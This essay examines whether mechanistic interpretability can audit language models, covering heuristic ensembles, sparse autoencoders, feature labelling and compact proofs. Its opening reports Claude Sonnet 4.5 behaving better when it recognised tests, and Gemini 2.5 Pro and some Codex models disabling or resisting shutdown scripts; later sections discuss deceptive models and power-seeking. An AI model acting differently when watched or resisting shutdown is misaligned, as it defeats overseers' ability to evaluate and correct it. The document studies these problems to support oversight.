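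Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) uses Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to argue for less ambitious research. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on only two contrasting prompts to make a steering vector, a pattern that they could add to or subtract from that activity. When they subtracted it to weaken the model's awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had corrected a misleading test result while understanding very little of what was happening inside the model.

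The 8 per cent figure isn't a direct measurement of how the model behaves outside tests. The intervention only partly solved the problem, and Google DeepMind's team says the vector might itself have contained concepts related to misalignment, and so caused some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal. They don't think this happened, but an auditor would need to know more about the vector's effects to rule it out. A partial description can therefore create a need for more detail.

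Auditors sometimes don't need a description of a model's internals. The same team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. They predicted that a clearer instruction would fix this, and when they told the model that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so this explanation didn't cover every model.

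These cases fit a complaint in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* One participant says that an influential 2023 critique goes too far by extending its pessimism about mechanistic interpretability to more modest hopes for understanding a model's internals.

Premise 1 is much more plausible for claims that allow no exceptions. A commenter on Gao's essay argued that a person who wants to answer specific questions about a model perfectly, even with unlimited time for each one, would have to show that "there's no hidden structure anywhere in the AI" that makes the answer wrong. Suppose the first adding model had a 31st rule, which gave three points to the answer 0 whenever the first number was 777, and which never applied during the test. An auditor who had found the other 30 rules would confidently predict that the last digit of 777 + 5 would be 2, but the model would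 answer 0. This mistake would disprove a claim about every sum, but not a claim about most sums.

### Short procedures that give wrong answers

Premise 2 is true in the sense that a single procedure is easy to describe, but a short description doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A third model adds by moving round a circle with 200 positions, like a clock with 200 hours. It starts at the position of the first number and moves forward by the second. It gets all 10,000 test sums right because none of them reaches 200. For 150 + 70, it passes zero and stops at 20. This is a single, compact procedure, but it fails at exactly the same point as the 30 rules.

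An auditor who knew about the circle would predict the answer 20, just as an auditor who knew the second model's rules would predict 190. Both predictions depend on knowing how the model behaves outside the tested range, and the circle's only advantage is that it is quicker to describe. The helix in GPT-J, which breaks at 100, may be a real example of a compact method with a limited range.

The comparison with a single procedure is also unrealistic for many tasks. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians in images, it would have been "a solved problem ages ago". Arithmetic is unusual because people had a complete method for it before anyone trained a network to do it. No one has such a method for recognising pedestrians or judging whether a request is harmful, so an auditor can't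 avoid the difficulties of an ensemble by insisting on a model that follows a single procedure.

### How short a faithful account can be

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can explain a large model, mainly because the explanation would have to be so much smaller than the model. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. They argue that if such a short explanation were possible, developers could probably have built a far simpler model. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a more general position, that faithful explanations grow more complex along with the systems they explain, until they are useless to people. It replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are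 closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Since researchers can record and alter any part of a network, this is a good reason to expect that they can check an explanation, but not that the explanation will be short.

A kilobyte is a much stricter limit than premise 1 requires, though. Auditors can use long documents and computers, and they only need something much shorter than a table of outputs. The 30 rules already meet this standard, and their advantage grows with the size of the task. If both numbers run from 0 to N − 1, where N is a multiple of 10, there are N² sums, but a model of this kind needs only

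10 + N/5

rules: ten for the last digit and N/5 for the ranges. For N = 100, that means 30 rules against 10,000 sums. For N = 1,000, it means 210 rules against a million.

A faithful account can also be shorter than the list. One sentence covers all the last-digit rules, and another covers all the range rules, however many there are. Premise 3 is false of the first adding model because its rules follow a regular pattern. The description of the second model needs an extra clause for its unusual top range. If every rule had its own irregular boundary and weight, no description could be much shorter than the list. Whether premise 3 is true thus depends on how irregular the ensemble is, which researchers have to investigate for each model.

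Many of the arithmetic neurons in Llama 3 8B seem to fit a shared pattern, but some don't. In small networks trained on modular addition, researchers have compressed many neurons into a single formula. Google DeepMind's team has a similar impression of language models in general. They think the models have some "legible structure", which reveals the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also affect performance. They add that their case for pragmatic research doesn't depend on this view being right, and they are content with strategies that ignore the messy part or limit its effects.

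Whether an auditor can safely ignore the tail depends on where the dangerous behaviour comes from. Hendrycks and Hiscott believe that compression loses edge cases, the unusual situations for which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that risks often arise there. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, is more hopeful. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he guesses that important capabilities, including deception, are probably in the cleaner part of the network, though he says he can't be sure. Each view may be right about a different kind of failure. Sustained deception has to work across many situations, which seems to require a general mechanism, whereas a mistake about one rare drug interaction could come from a single obscure rule.

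In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand. They call this the Explanatory View Hypothesis. Hendrycks and Hiscott, by contrast, consider the existence of such explanations only an assumption. Even if the hypothesis is true, the explanation in a given network could be thousands of rules long.

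A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay asked whether researchers could divide all the relevant inputs into small groups and explain the model's behaviour on each, without any explanation that covers them all. This could well be true of a heuristic ensemble. An auditor could then predict behaviour within each group but would have no basis for predicting it on an input that belonged to none of them.

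The length of the account also depends on how developers train the model. Gao compares his group's recent work with a circuit published in 2022. That circuit used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour in a small model, and it left out the multi-layer perceptrons. His group's method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but the group had to train new models with far fewer connections instead of explaining existing ones. Gao expects the technique to extend to existing models but hasn't shown that it does. So premise 3 may be true of today's models without being true of every neural network.

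### Completing the list and checking it

Even a moderately regular ensemble may be too large for anyone to examine fully. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months of intensive work on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to find a group of components that seemed to perform one specific task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components performed worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved too. There is also reason to doubt that researchers can tell when a list of a model's rules is complete. Google DeepMind's team reports that its tools for splitting a model's activity into features always leave some of it unexplained, and that a larger version of a tool finds new concepts in what the smaller one missed.

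*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) focuses more on what an auditor could learn from a complete list of a model's features. It calls the proposal to make such a list and look for dangerous features "doomed from the start". A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that can recognise a dangerous object. The essay's analogy is that the danger of individual atoms tells us little about the danger of what people can assemble from them. Its author admits to erring on the side of overly strong claims, and "doomed" seems to be an example. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a complete list with no entry related to bioweapons. Such a list would be useful even if the other labels were hard to judge.

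The objection about assemblies is still serious. An auditor who checked the first adding model's 30 rules one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them, because each gives its points to the right answers whenever it applies. But the model fails on 150 + 70 because a rule is missing, and inspecting the existing rules won't reveal that unless the auditor also checks which inputs they don't cover.

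Automation could help with the number of rules. Language models can already propose labels for neurons and features in bulk, though these labels also need checking. Nanda says large numbers of advanced AI systems might one day inspect every feature in detail, but he can't predict what this would achieve. If the rules simply add points, automated auditors could calculate the total from the conditions and weights without examining every combination separately (3,200 neurons form more than five million pairs alone). They would still have to work out which rules apply together on untried inputs. In a real network, neurons in earlier layers also affect whether later ones activate, so the contributions don't simply add up from start to finish.

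Another way to deal with an incomplete list is to use only the part of the model that appears on it. Nanda asks whether researchers would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model before they could rule out deception. A commenter on the post proposed that someone who understood 99.9 per cent could run that part alone, leaving out anything that might be hidden in the rest. This would work for the adding model with the 31st rule, because an auditor who ran only the 30 known rules would remove the exception for 777 without having discovered it.

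Others in the discussion doubted that this was practical. One wrote that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of the small part of a model it tries to explain. Another worried that 99.9 per cent of a model would still include a very long tail of heuristics, and that no one knows what might emerge from combining many things that make sense individually. Removing the unknown rules would not remove unknown effects of the known ones, and it would sacrifice any useful skills that depended on the removed part.

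In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda said that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and that he doesn't expect anything else to do so either. He also said that people shouldn't give up on the field because of this. Evidence that falls short of a guarantee can still raise or lower an auditor's confidence in a model.

Models that use a single general method also lack this guarantee. If a model adds in columns but also contains the rule about 777, an auditor could understand its column addition perfectly and still be wrong about 777 + 5. Ruling out such exceptions requires searching the whole network here too. The search is harder in an ensemble because an extra rule is less conspicuous. A rule that responds only to 777 would look suspicious beside a complete method of addition, but it could easily pass for one more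 heuristic among 3,200 neurons that each respond to some pattern in the numbers.

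## Listing and checking every rule

An auditor with a complete list of a model's rules could find the one about 777 by reading every entry. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hoped for something similar in large neural networks. He wrote that safety requires claims such as "a model will never lie", but machine learning normally deals with average performance over a distribution of inputs. A complete set of features might let researchers check such claims, because it would cover all of the model's behaviour "in some sense". He called the idea vague and highly speculative. This plan of listing every feature and looking for dangerous ones is usually called enumerative safety, a name that *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* credits to Neel Nanda.

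A feature is a property that the network represents in its activity, such as "the first number is even". A heuristic connects features to an effect on the output, so a list of features includes the heuristics' conditions but not their effects. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) compares a complete list of features to a universal quantifier, the "for all" of logic. Being able to make statements about all of a network's features is a large step towards showing that certain kinds of circuit don't exist in it.

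To list and check every rule, an auditor has to divide the network into parts, label them, measure how much of the model's behaviour the labelled parts account for, check each part, and check what the parts do in combination. This takes an afternoon for a model with 30 rules, but in a language model even dividing the network is difficult.

### Dividing the network into parts

Neurons are the obvious parts to list, but many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates this with small networks trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When the features were always present, each neuron represented just one. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, until every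 neuron responded to several. At intermediate stages, a neuron's strongest activations nearly all came from one main feature, while its weaker activations came from others. If the same happens in Llama3-8B, a label based on the prompts that activate a neuron most will describe its main feature and miss the others.

Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders to look for features that are spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild the model's activity at one layer from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few of them at a time. If x is the list of numbers that makes up the activity, the autoencoder approximates it as

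x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where each d is a fixed pattern, each f measures how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping almost all the f values at zero. Each pattern then counts as a candidate feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, for example, used dictionaries with 64 times as many patterns as x has numbers, and allowed only 32 patterns to be active at once.

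The difference between x and x̂ is the residue, the activity that the dictionary doesn't explain. To see how much it matters, researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and measure how much its error in predicting text rises. They usually compare this rise with the one caused by replacing the layer's activity with zeros. Suppose the error is normally 2.0, but is 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10.0 with zeros. Leaving out the residue then raises the error by 0.4, which is 5 per cent of the 8.0 rise caused by zeros. Even so, a model with an error of 2.4 may be much less capable than one with an error of 2.0, and the percentage doesn't show which skills it has lost. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still counted incompleteness among the field's open problems.

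A larger dictionary usually leaves less residue, but it isn't necessarily better. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a hypothetical model that represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A dictionary with too much room could list the nine combinations, such as "red triangle", instead of the six features the model uses. A large enough dictionary could have a separate entry for every example in its training data, which would explain nothing. Nobody knows in advance how many features a model has, so an auditor can't tell from the length of a list whether it's too short or too long. The essay reports that Anthropic's researchers thought there might be orders of magnitude more features than the 34 million in their dictionary.

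Parameter decomposition divides up the network's weights instead of its activity. It looks for components that add up to the original weights, chosen so that only a few are needed to produce the model's output on any one input. This comes closer to listing rules, because the weights determine what the network does with its features. Since the components add up to the whole network, the list is complete, but some components may make no sense to anyone. The method also learns which weights belong together by running the network on sample inputs. If none of those inputs contains 777, the weights behind the rule about 777 will still be in the decomposition, but probably not as a separate component that an auditor would notice.

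### Different lists from the same model

If a model has one true set of features, two attempts to find it should produce similar lists. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same text in the same order. Each learned a dictionary of 32,768 features, and only the random numbers from which training started were different. The researchers matched each feature in one dictionary to a counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if the pattern that detects it and the pattern that represents it both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the counterpart's (1 means that two patterns point in the same direction). The dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of their features. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features,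 the figure was 30 per cent.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The closest feature in the other autoencoder responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. An auditor who had trained only the second autoencoder might never have learned that the model distinguishes these citations.

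Combining the lists from several runs helps only a little. After Paulo and Belrose had done nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary were still missing from the other eight. The nine dictionaries together would therefore contain roughly 100,000 features that only one run had found, three times as many features as any single dictionary holds. The share of features found in only one dictionary fell slowly as they added runs, and the trend suggested that it would level off well above zero.

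How much the results disagree depends on the method. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises total feature activity instead of fixing the number of active features, gave more consistent results. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries found that over 90 per cent of features were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. An auditor can therefore make a list more repeatable by shortening it, but the shorter list loses detail needed to claim that a rule is absent.

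Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not an exhaustive list of the features the model really uses. Two dictionaries can divide the activity differently and both be accurate. Either may be good enough for predicting behaviour, but the difference matters more when claiming that a mechanism is absent, because a mechanism that appears as one alarming entry in one dictionary might be split among several harmless-looking entries in another.

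### How well automatic labels work

No one can describe 131,000 features by hand, so researchers show a language model examples of text that activates a feature and ask it for a description. To test the description, they give a language model the description and some new passages, and ask which passages activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose did this for the features of two Pythia autoencoders, using 100 passages that activated each feature and 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. A quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8.

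A label that scores 0.72 can still be a poor predictor of when a rare feature is active. Suppose one passage in a thousand activates the feature, and the label is right about 72 per cent of the passages that activate it and 72 per cent of those that don't. Out of 100,000 passages, 100 activate the feature, and the label correctly picks out 72 of them. It also wrongly picks out 27,972 others. Almost all the passages it picks out are therefore wrong, even though the label describes the feature better than chance.

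Heap and colleagues found a more basic problem when they trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, automatic labels for the random networks' features scored about as well as labels for the trained networks' features, even though the random networks had learned nothing. The difference was clearer in the smallest models. Labels scored close to chance only in a control experiment where the researchers replaced each token's representation with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

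The random networks' features seem to have been easy to label because they were simple. Many responded to just one token or a few, a pattern that even an untrained network can pass on from its input. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, but the random networks' features showed no such increase in complexity. Heap and colleagues accept that some features reflect what a model has learned, and they cite a study of chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. But they argue that a high average labelling score can't by itself show that features reflect learning. The arithmetic labels have better support, because ablating the labelled neurons changed the model's answers.

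More capable language models will probably write better labels than the models of early 2025 did, but an auditor would still have to compare the labels' scores with scores for random networks. Olah also doubts that people should trust one AI system to assess the safety of another. He thinks there may be ways around this problem, but worries that many of them would make interpretability more likely to fail when other safety methods fail.

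### What the unlabelled neurons could do

For each arithmetic operation, Nikankin and colleagues labelled 91 per cent of the 3,200 important neurons, leaving 288 unlabelled. Whether that is good coverage depends on what the auditor wants to claim.

To predict an answer from the labelled rules, the auditor needs to know how much the unlabelled neurons could change it. The number of unlabelled neurons is a poor guide, because 9 per cent of the neurons could account for 1 per cent of the total effect or 40 per cent. Suppose the labelled rules favour one answer over the next most favoured by a margin m, and the unlabelled neurons could change that margin by at most u. The prediction holds whenever m is greater than u. If each of the 288 unlabelled neurons could change the margin by at most 0.01, together they could change it by at most 2.88, and every prediction with a larger margin would hold.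 In a real network, the auditor would also have to allow for neurons that affect the answer indirectly, through later layers, and proving such a limit for every input is a separate problem.

For familiar inputs, the auditor can skip this calculation and test the labelled rules on a random sample of sums, because any mismatches with the model's answers already include the effect of the unlabelled neurons. The results don't apply to out-of-distribution inputs, where a neuron that has little effect on sums below 300 may have a large effect.

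An auditor can't establish that a rule is absent while even one neuron is unlabelled. If one of the 288 implemented a forbidden rule, an auditor who examined 100 of them at random would miss it about 65 per cent of the time. Examining all 288 wouldn't prove the rule absent either, because a labelled neuron may have a secondary function that its label doesn't cover.

The neurons left off the list are an even bigger gap. The 3,200 neurons are only about 1.5 per cent of those in the layers concerned. Nikankin and colleagues chose them for their effect on ordinary arithmetic prompts, so this procedure would miss a rule that never applies to those prompts. The rule about 777 would be among the other 98.5 per cent, and labelling all 3,200 neurons perfectly would not help the auditor find it.

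### Why more rules can go with wrong answers

Llama3-8B's errors don't seem to come from a shortage of rules, so an auditor probably couldn't predict them by looking for prompts that too few rules cover. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model had answered correctly with 50 that it had answered incorrectly. They counted the heuristic neurons associated with each prompt and found more, on average, for the prompts it had answered incorrectly.

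They then measured how strongly the neurons supported the correct answer. For a possible answer r, the direct effect of all the heuristic neurons together is

push(r) = a₁w₁(r) + a₂w₂(r) + … + aₙwₙ(r),

where a is a neuron's activation on the prompt and w(r) is the amount by which each unit of activation raises or lowers the logit of r. On average, the push towards the correct answer was slightly larger for the prompts the model got right. The researchers conclude that the main reason for the errors is weak support for the correct answer, not a lack of heuristics. This comparison involved only 100 prompts and the difference was small, so it explains what tends to go wrong better than it predicts which sums will go wrong.

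For example, suppose that on one prompt, five rules each add 0.2 to the correct answer, for a total of 1.0, while two rules each add 0.6 to a wrong answer, for a total of 1.2. On a second prompt, only three rules support the correct answer, but each adds 0.5, for a total of 1.5, and a wrong answer again gets 1.2. The model gets only the first prompt wrong, even though more rules support the correct answer there. An auditor with a list of every rule and its condition, but not its strength, would mistakenly pick the second prompt as the more likely failure.

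The conditions on the list can also be inaccurate. Nikankin and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates for most prompts with an even first number but not for "226 − 68 =". An auditor using the list would count this neuron as supporting the answer, though it contributes nothing on that prompt. To predict errors, an auditor needs each neuron's actual activation on the prompt and its effect on the possible answers.

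The auditor needs to know how strongly the rules support the other answers as well as the correct one. Even when the correct answer has strong support, the model makes a mistake if another answer, such as a neighbouring number, gets a higher total. This may be one reason why the difference between correct and incorrect prompts was so small. The auditor could compare all the answers using the full set of activations and weights, but that would mean running part of the model rather than reading a list of its rules.

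### Checking the parts

A search for dangerous features in a capable model will almost certainly find some. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new version of work that Anthropic first published in 2024, describes features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to unsafe code, bias, deception, power-seeking and criminal information. When the researchers increased or reduced these features, the model's output changed in ways that fitted the labels. But they don't think the existence of such features should change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is. They want to know when the features activate, and they think a satisfactory analysis would have to include the circuits the features belong to.

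This makes the auditor's job much harder than searching a list of labels for forbidden words. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* argues that what a feature means depends on how the network uses it. It describes features in small Pythia models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. The text that most strongly activated many of these features suggested a narrower role than they played in the circuit. Other features might have no obvious meaning outside the computation, like a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. An auditor who looked only at the inputs that activate such a feature could easily mislabel it or dismiss it as noise.

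According to the essay, a model may also know things that have no feature of their own. A chess program could explicitly represent how knights move, or it could have many circuits and heuristics that together produce legal knight moves without representing the rule anywhere. If a model's knowledge of how to make a weapon were tacit in this way, a complete list of its features would not include that knowledge. This seems a realistic possibility for an ensemble of heuristics, since the ensemble adds without any one neuron representing addition.

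Dangerous properties may also depend on parts that nobody would want to remove. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* gives the example of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which probably draws on features for the date, the location and its users' needs, all of which are useful to an ordinary assistant. The essay also quotes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who points out that a deceptive model that has never had an opportunity to seize power need not contain a plan to do so, just as a factory-cleaning robot has no plan for finding itself in a jungle. The model might still make such a plan when the opportunity arose. An auditor could therefore miss the danger even after finding and correctly labelling every feature beforehand.

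### Checking the combinations

If parts that are harmless alone can cause harm together, the auditor also has to check combinations. A set of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so doubling the number of parts multiplies the number of pairs by about four and the number of triples by about eight.

| Parts | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 30 rules in the adding model | 435 | 4,060 |
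| 3,200 neurons for one operation | 5.1 million | 5.5 billion |
| 131,000 features in one layer of Llama 3 8B | 8.6 billion | 375 trillion |

An arithmetic answer may depend on dozens of neurons, so a full check would also need to cover groups larger than triples. The 3,200 neurons form about 10⁹⁶³ groups of all sizes, far too many for any automated system to check one by one.

Defenders of this approach can reply that automated labelling already works reasonably well and that only a few rules matter at any one time. In an autoencoder that allows 32 active features, a single activation pattern involves just 496 pairs and 4,960 triples. An auditor who wanted to know why a model gave a particular answer could ignore the rest of the dictionary, and might accept any set of rules that accurately reproduced the answer, even if another training run would have found different ones. This is a good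 reply for explaining answers that the model has already given. It is weaker for untested inputs, which may activate groups of features that no one has seen together. To support an absence claim, the auditor would have to consider every group that some input could activate.

The reply also assumes that people can understand a system if they understand its parts. Logic gates are a counterexample. Anyone can learn in a minute what one gate in a computer chip does, but someone who knew only what each gate did and how the gates were connected would have little idea what the chip was for. The defenders respond that understanding a computer means following huge numbers of gates at once, while a language model's answer depends on far fewer heuristics.

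Whether that is true depends on how the rules are connected, which researchers can measure. If each rule depended directly on only five rules in the layer before it, tracing one rule back through four layers could involve 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 others, or fewer if many branches led to the same rules. The comparison with logic gates is therefore fair if the rules mainly set the conditions for one another, but not if most of them just add to the answer.

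Engineers can understand a chip because its designers grouped the gates into larger units, such as adders and memory. Olah hopes that neural networks have a comparable organisation. He points to families of features that follow a common pattern, such as neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. With 1,000 tokens and ten languages, such a family would have 10,000 members, but one description with two variables would cover them all. *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that safety claims have to hold for the full distribution of inputs and beyond it, so an account of the model on a narrow range is not enough. Checking one description instead of 10,000 features would save an auditor a great deal of work, but the auditor would likewise have to show that every feature fits the description, since a single exception could be the rule the audit was meant to find.

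## Proving performance bounds from an account of the mechanism

A description that doesn't fit every feature can still be useful if someone can prove how much the exceptions could hurt performance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses an account of a network's mechanism to prove a minimum accuracy, and lowers that minimum to allow for whatever the account leaves out.

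They do this with a verifier, a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number. A separate mathematical argument, which people only have to write once, shows that the number is never higher than the true accuracy. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, give the verifier the explanation as a second input and require that

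V(weights, explanation) ≤ true accuracy

for every explanation, including false ones. A bad explanation can therefore make the guarantee useless, but it can't make it wrong.

The quality of such a proof depends on its tightness and on how much computation the verifier needs. Tightness is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy, so a perfect score is 1. The record of the verifier's computation is part of the proof, so a proof that needs less computation is also shorter, or more compact.

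A verifier that always returns 0 as its lower bound on accuracy is never wrong and needs no computation. At the other extreme, brute force finds the exact accuracy by running the network on every possible input, but this soon takes far too much computation as the number of inputs grows. For the adding model with 30 rules, brute force requires checking 10,000 sums, while an auditor who knows the rules can prove the same 100 per cent accuracy by checking 30 conditions.

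### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no multi-layer perceptron. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, so the researchers could measure accuracy by brute force, running each model on every list. The average was 99.92 per cent. They also tried their approach on 604 models for lists of other lengths.

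The attention head gives much more weight to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the weight by about 3.4. It then copies the numbers it attends to into the output, so the largest gets the highest logit. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but very few lists contain only numbers that small.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which use this account to different degrees. One strategy treats complicated lists as mixtures of simpler ones. Because attention combines information by weighted averaging, the researchers could prove that a model which gets lists such as 5, 5, 41, 17 and 20, 20, 41, 17 right must also get 5, 20, 41, 17 right. The verifier then only has to consider the largest number, the last number and one other. Strategies that need less computation consider only two numbers at a time and approximate the rest.

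| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without separating out averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Two at a time, with a cruder estimate of one component | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Knowing the mechanism reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million, while lowering the accuracy that could be proven by less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation further lowered the provable accuracy much more.

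The gap between 70.2 and 34.9 per cent comes from one trick. Suppose the model's margin in favour of the right answer is the sum of two terms that both depend on y, which is either 0 or 1. The terms are 0 and 10 when y is 0, and 10 and 0 when y is 1, so their sum is always 10. A verifier that minimises each term separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, even though y can't be 0 and 1 at once. The researchers avoided much of this underestimate by moving the part of the second term that varies with y into the first before minimising. They could tell where this would help because they knew which quantities in the model barely varied.

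To measure understanding, the researchers estimated how many free numbers someone would still need to describe the model if a proof's assumptions were correct. A lower count means more understanding. The count was about a billion for brute force, about 16,000 for the three-number proof, and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the proofs that took the least computation, so shorter proofs went with more understanding. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be tighter for models that fitted the account more closely. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and say they learned nothing fundamentally new from the proofs about how the models work.

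### Why small errors ruin a worst-case bound

Gross and colleagues identify "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle. These are small differences between the account and the network that follow no pattern anyone can describe. In the list models, the attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights, and a simple approximation of the combined table has only a small error. But when the researchers approximated each table separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

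The same thing can happen when a model adds up many rules. Suppose an ensemble has 100 rules, and according to the auditor's account each adds 0.05 to the margin in favour of the right answer, for a total of 5.0. Each rule's actual contribution can differ from the account by up to 0.06 in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, most of them cancel, and their total is usually no more than about 0.06 × √100 = 0.6, which is too small to change the answer. But the verifier has to allow for an input on which all 100 errors count against the right answer. They would add up to 6.0, which is more than the margin, so the verifier can't guarantee that the model answers correctly.

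Adding more rules of the same kind doesn't help the proof. With 10,000 rules, the margin is 500 and the typical error is about 6, so the model is more reliable. But the proof still fails because the worst-case error is 600, which exceeds the margin. This makes performance bounds harder to prove for an ensemble than for a compact procedure. A compact procedure that produced a margin of 5.0 in three steps, each with an error of at most 0.06, would have a worst-case error of only 0.18, provided that no step magnified earlier errors.

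Errors can also grow from layer to layer. If each layer can triple the error it receives and add 0.01 of its own, the upper bound on the error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.04 after two, 0.13 after three and 1.21 after five. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, which would put the bound at about nine trillion.

An auditor can calculate the real errors for any single input and will usually find that they cancel, but doing this for every input is brute force again. To avoid brute force, the auditor needs an explanation of the cancellation that covers many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, and suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases. In AXRP's *40* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross describes projects that instead fine-tune networks to suppress the noise. This could make the networks easier to prove things about, but a proof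 about a fine-tuned network doesn't apply to the original.

### Many neurons with one formula

The worst case shrinks if researchers find a pattern in what looked like many separate parts. Wu and colleagues found such a pattern in networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Each network receives two rearrangements and has to name the single one that has the same effect as the first followed by the second. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible questions.

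Two earlier studies had explained such networks in different ways. Wu and colleagues found that the neurons come in families. Each family is based on a small set of points that the rearrangements only swap among themselves, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. A family has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points, so five points require at least 25 neurons, but one formula describes them all.

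The verifier uses this account to construct an idealised network. In the ideal version, symmetry makes all the questions equivalent, so the verifier can find the margin by running just one. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones. Any question for which the margin is larger than this distance counts as proven.

Wu and colleagues applied the verifier to 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them. It proved nothing about roughly half, although brute force measured an average accuracy of 100 per cent. Many of these networks differed from the account, for example because some pairs of points had no neuron. A verifier based on one of the earlier explanations proved nothing about any network.

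The researchers conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a bound of zero is only weak evidence against it, because they may have built a loose proof from a good explanation. Intervening in a network can instead seem to support a false explanation. When they repeated the experiments that had seemed to support the earlier explanation, they got similar results from a network for which it could not be true.

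*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example of many units that share one formula. It studies one-layer transformers that use the Pizza algorithm to add numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers knew the inputs and outputs of the layer of 512 neurons, but had no explanation of how it worked that was shorter than running it on every input.

On its own, each neuron looks like a partial rule, since it is active for some pairs of numbers and promotes some answers. Yip and colleagues discovered that the neurons work like the thin rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, a group of neurons together approximates the integral

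∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron has its own value of φ, k is a frequency that the whole group shares, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, four frequencies were enough to describe the main work of the whole layer.

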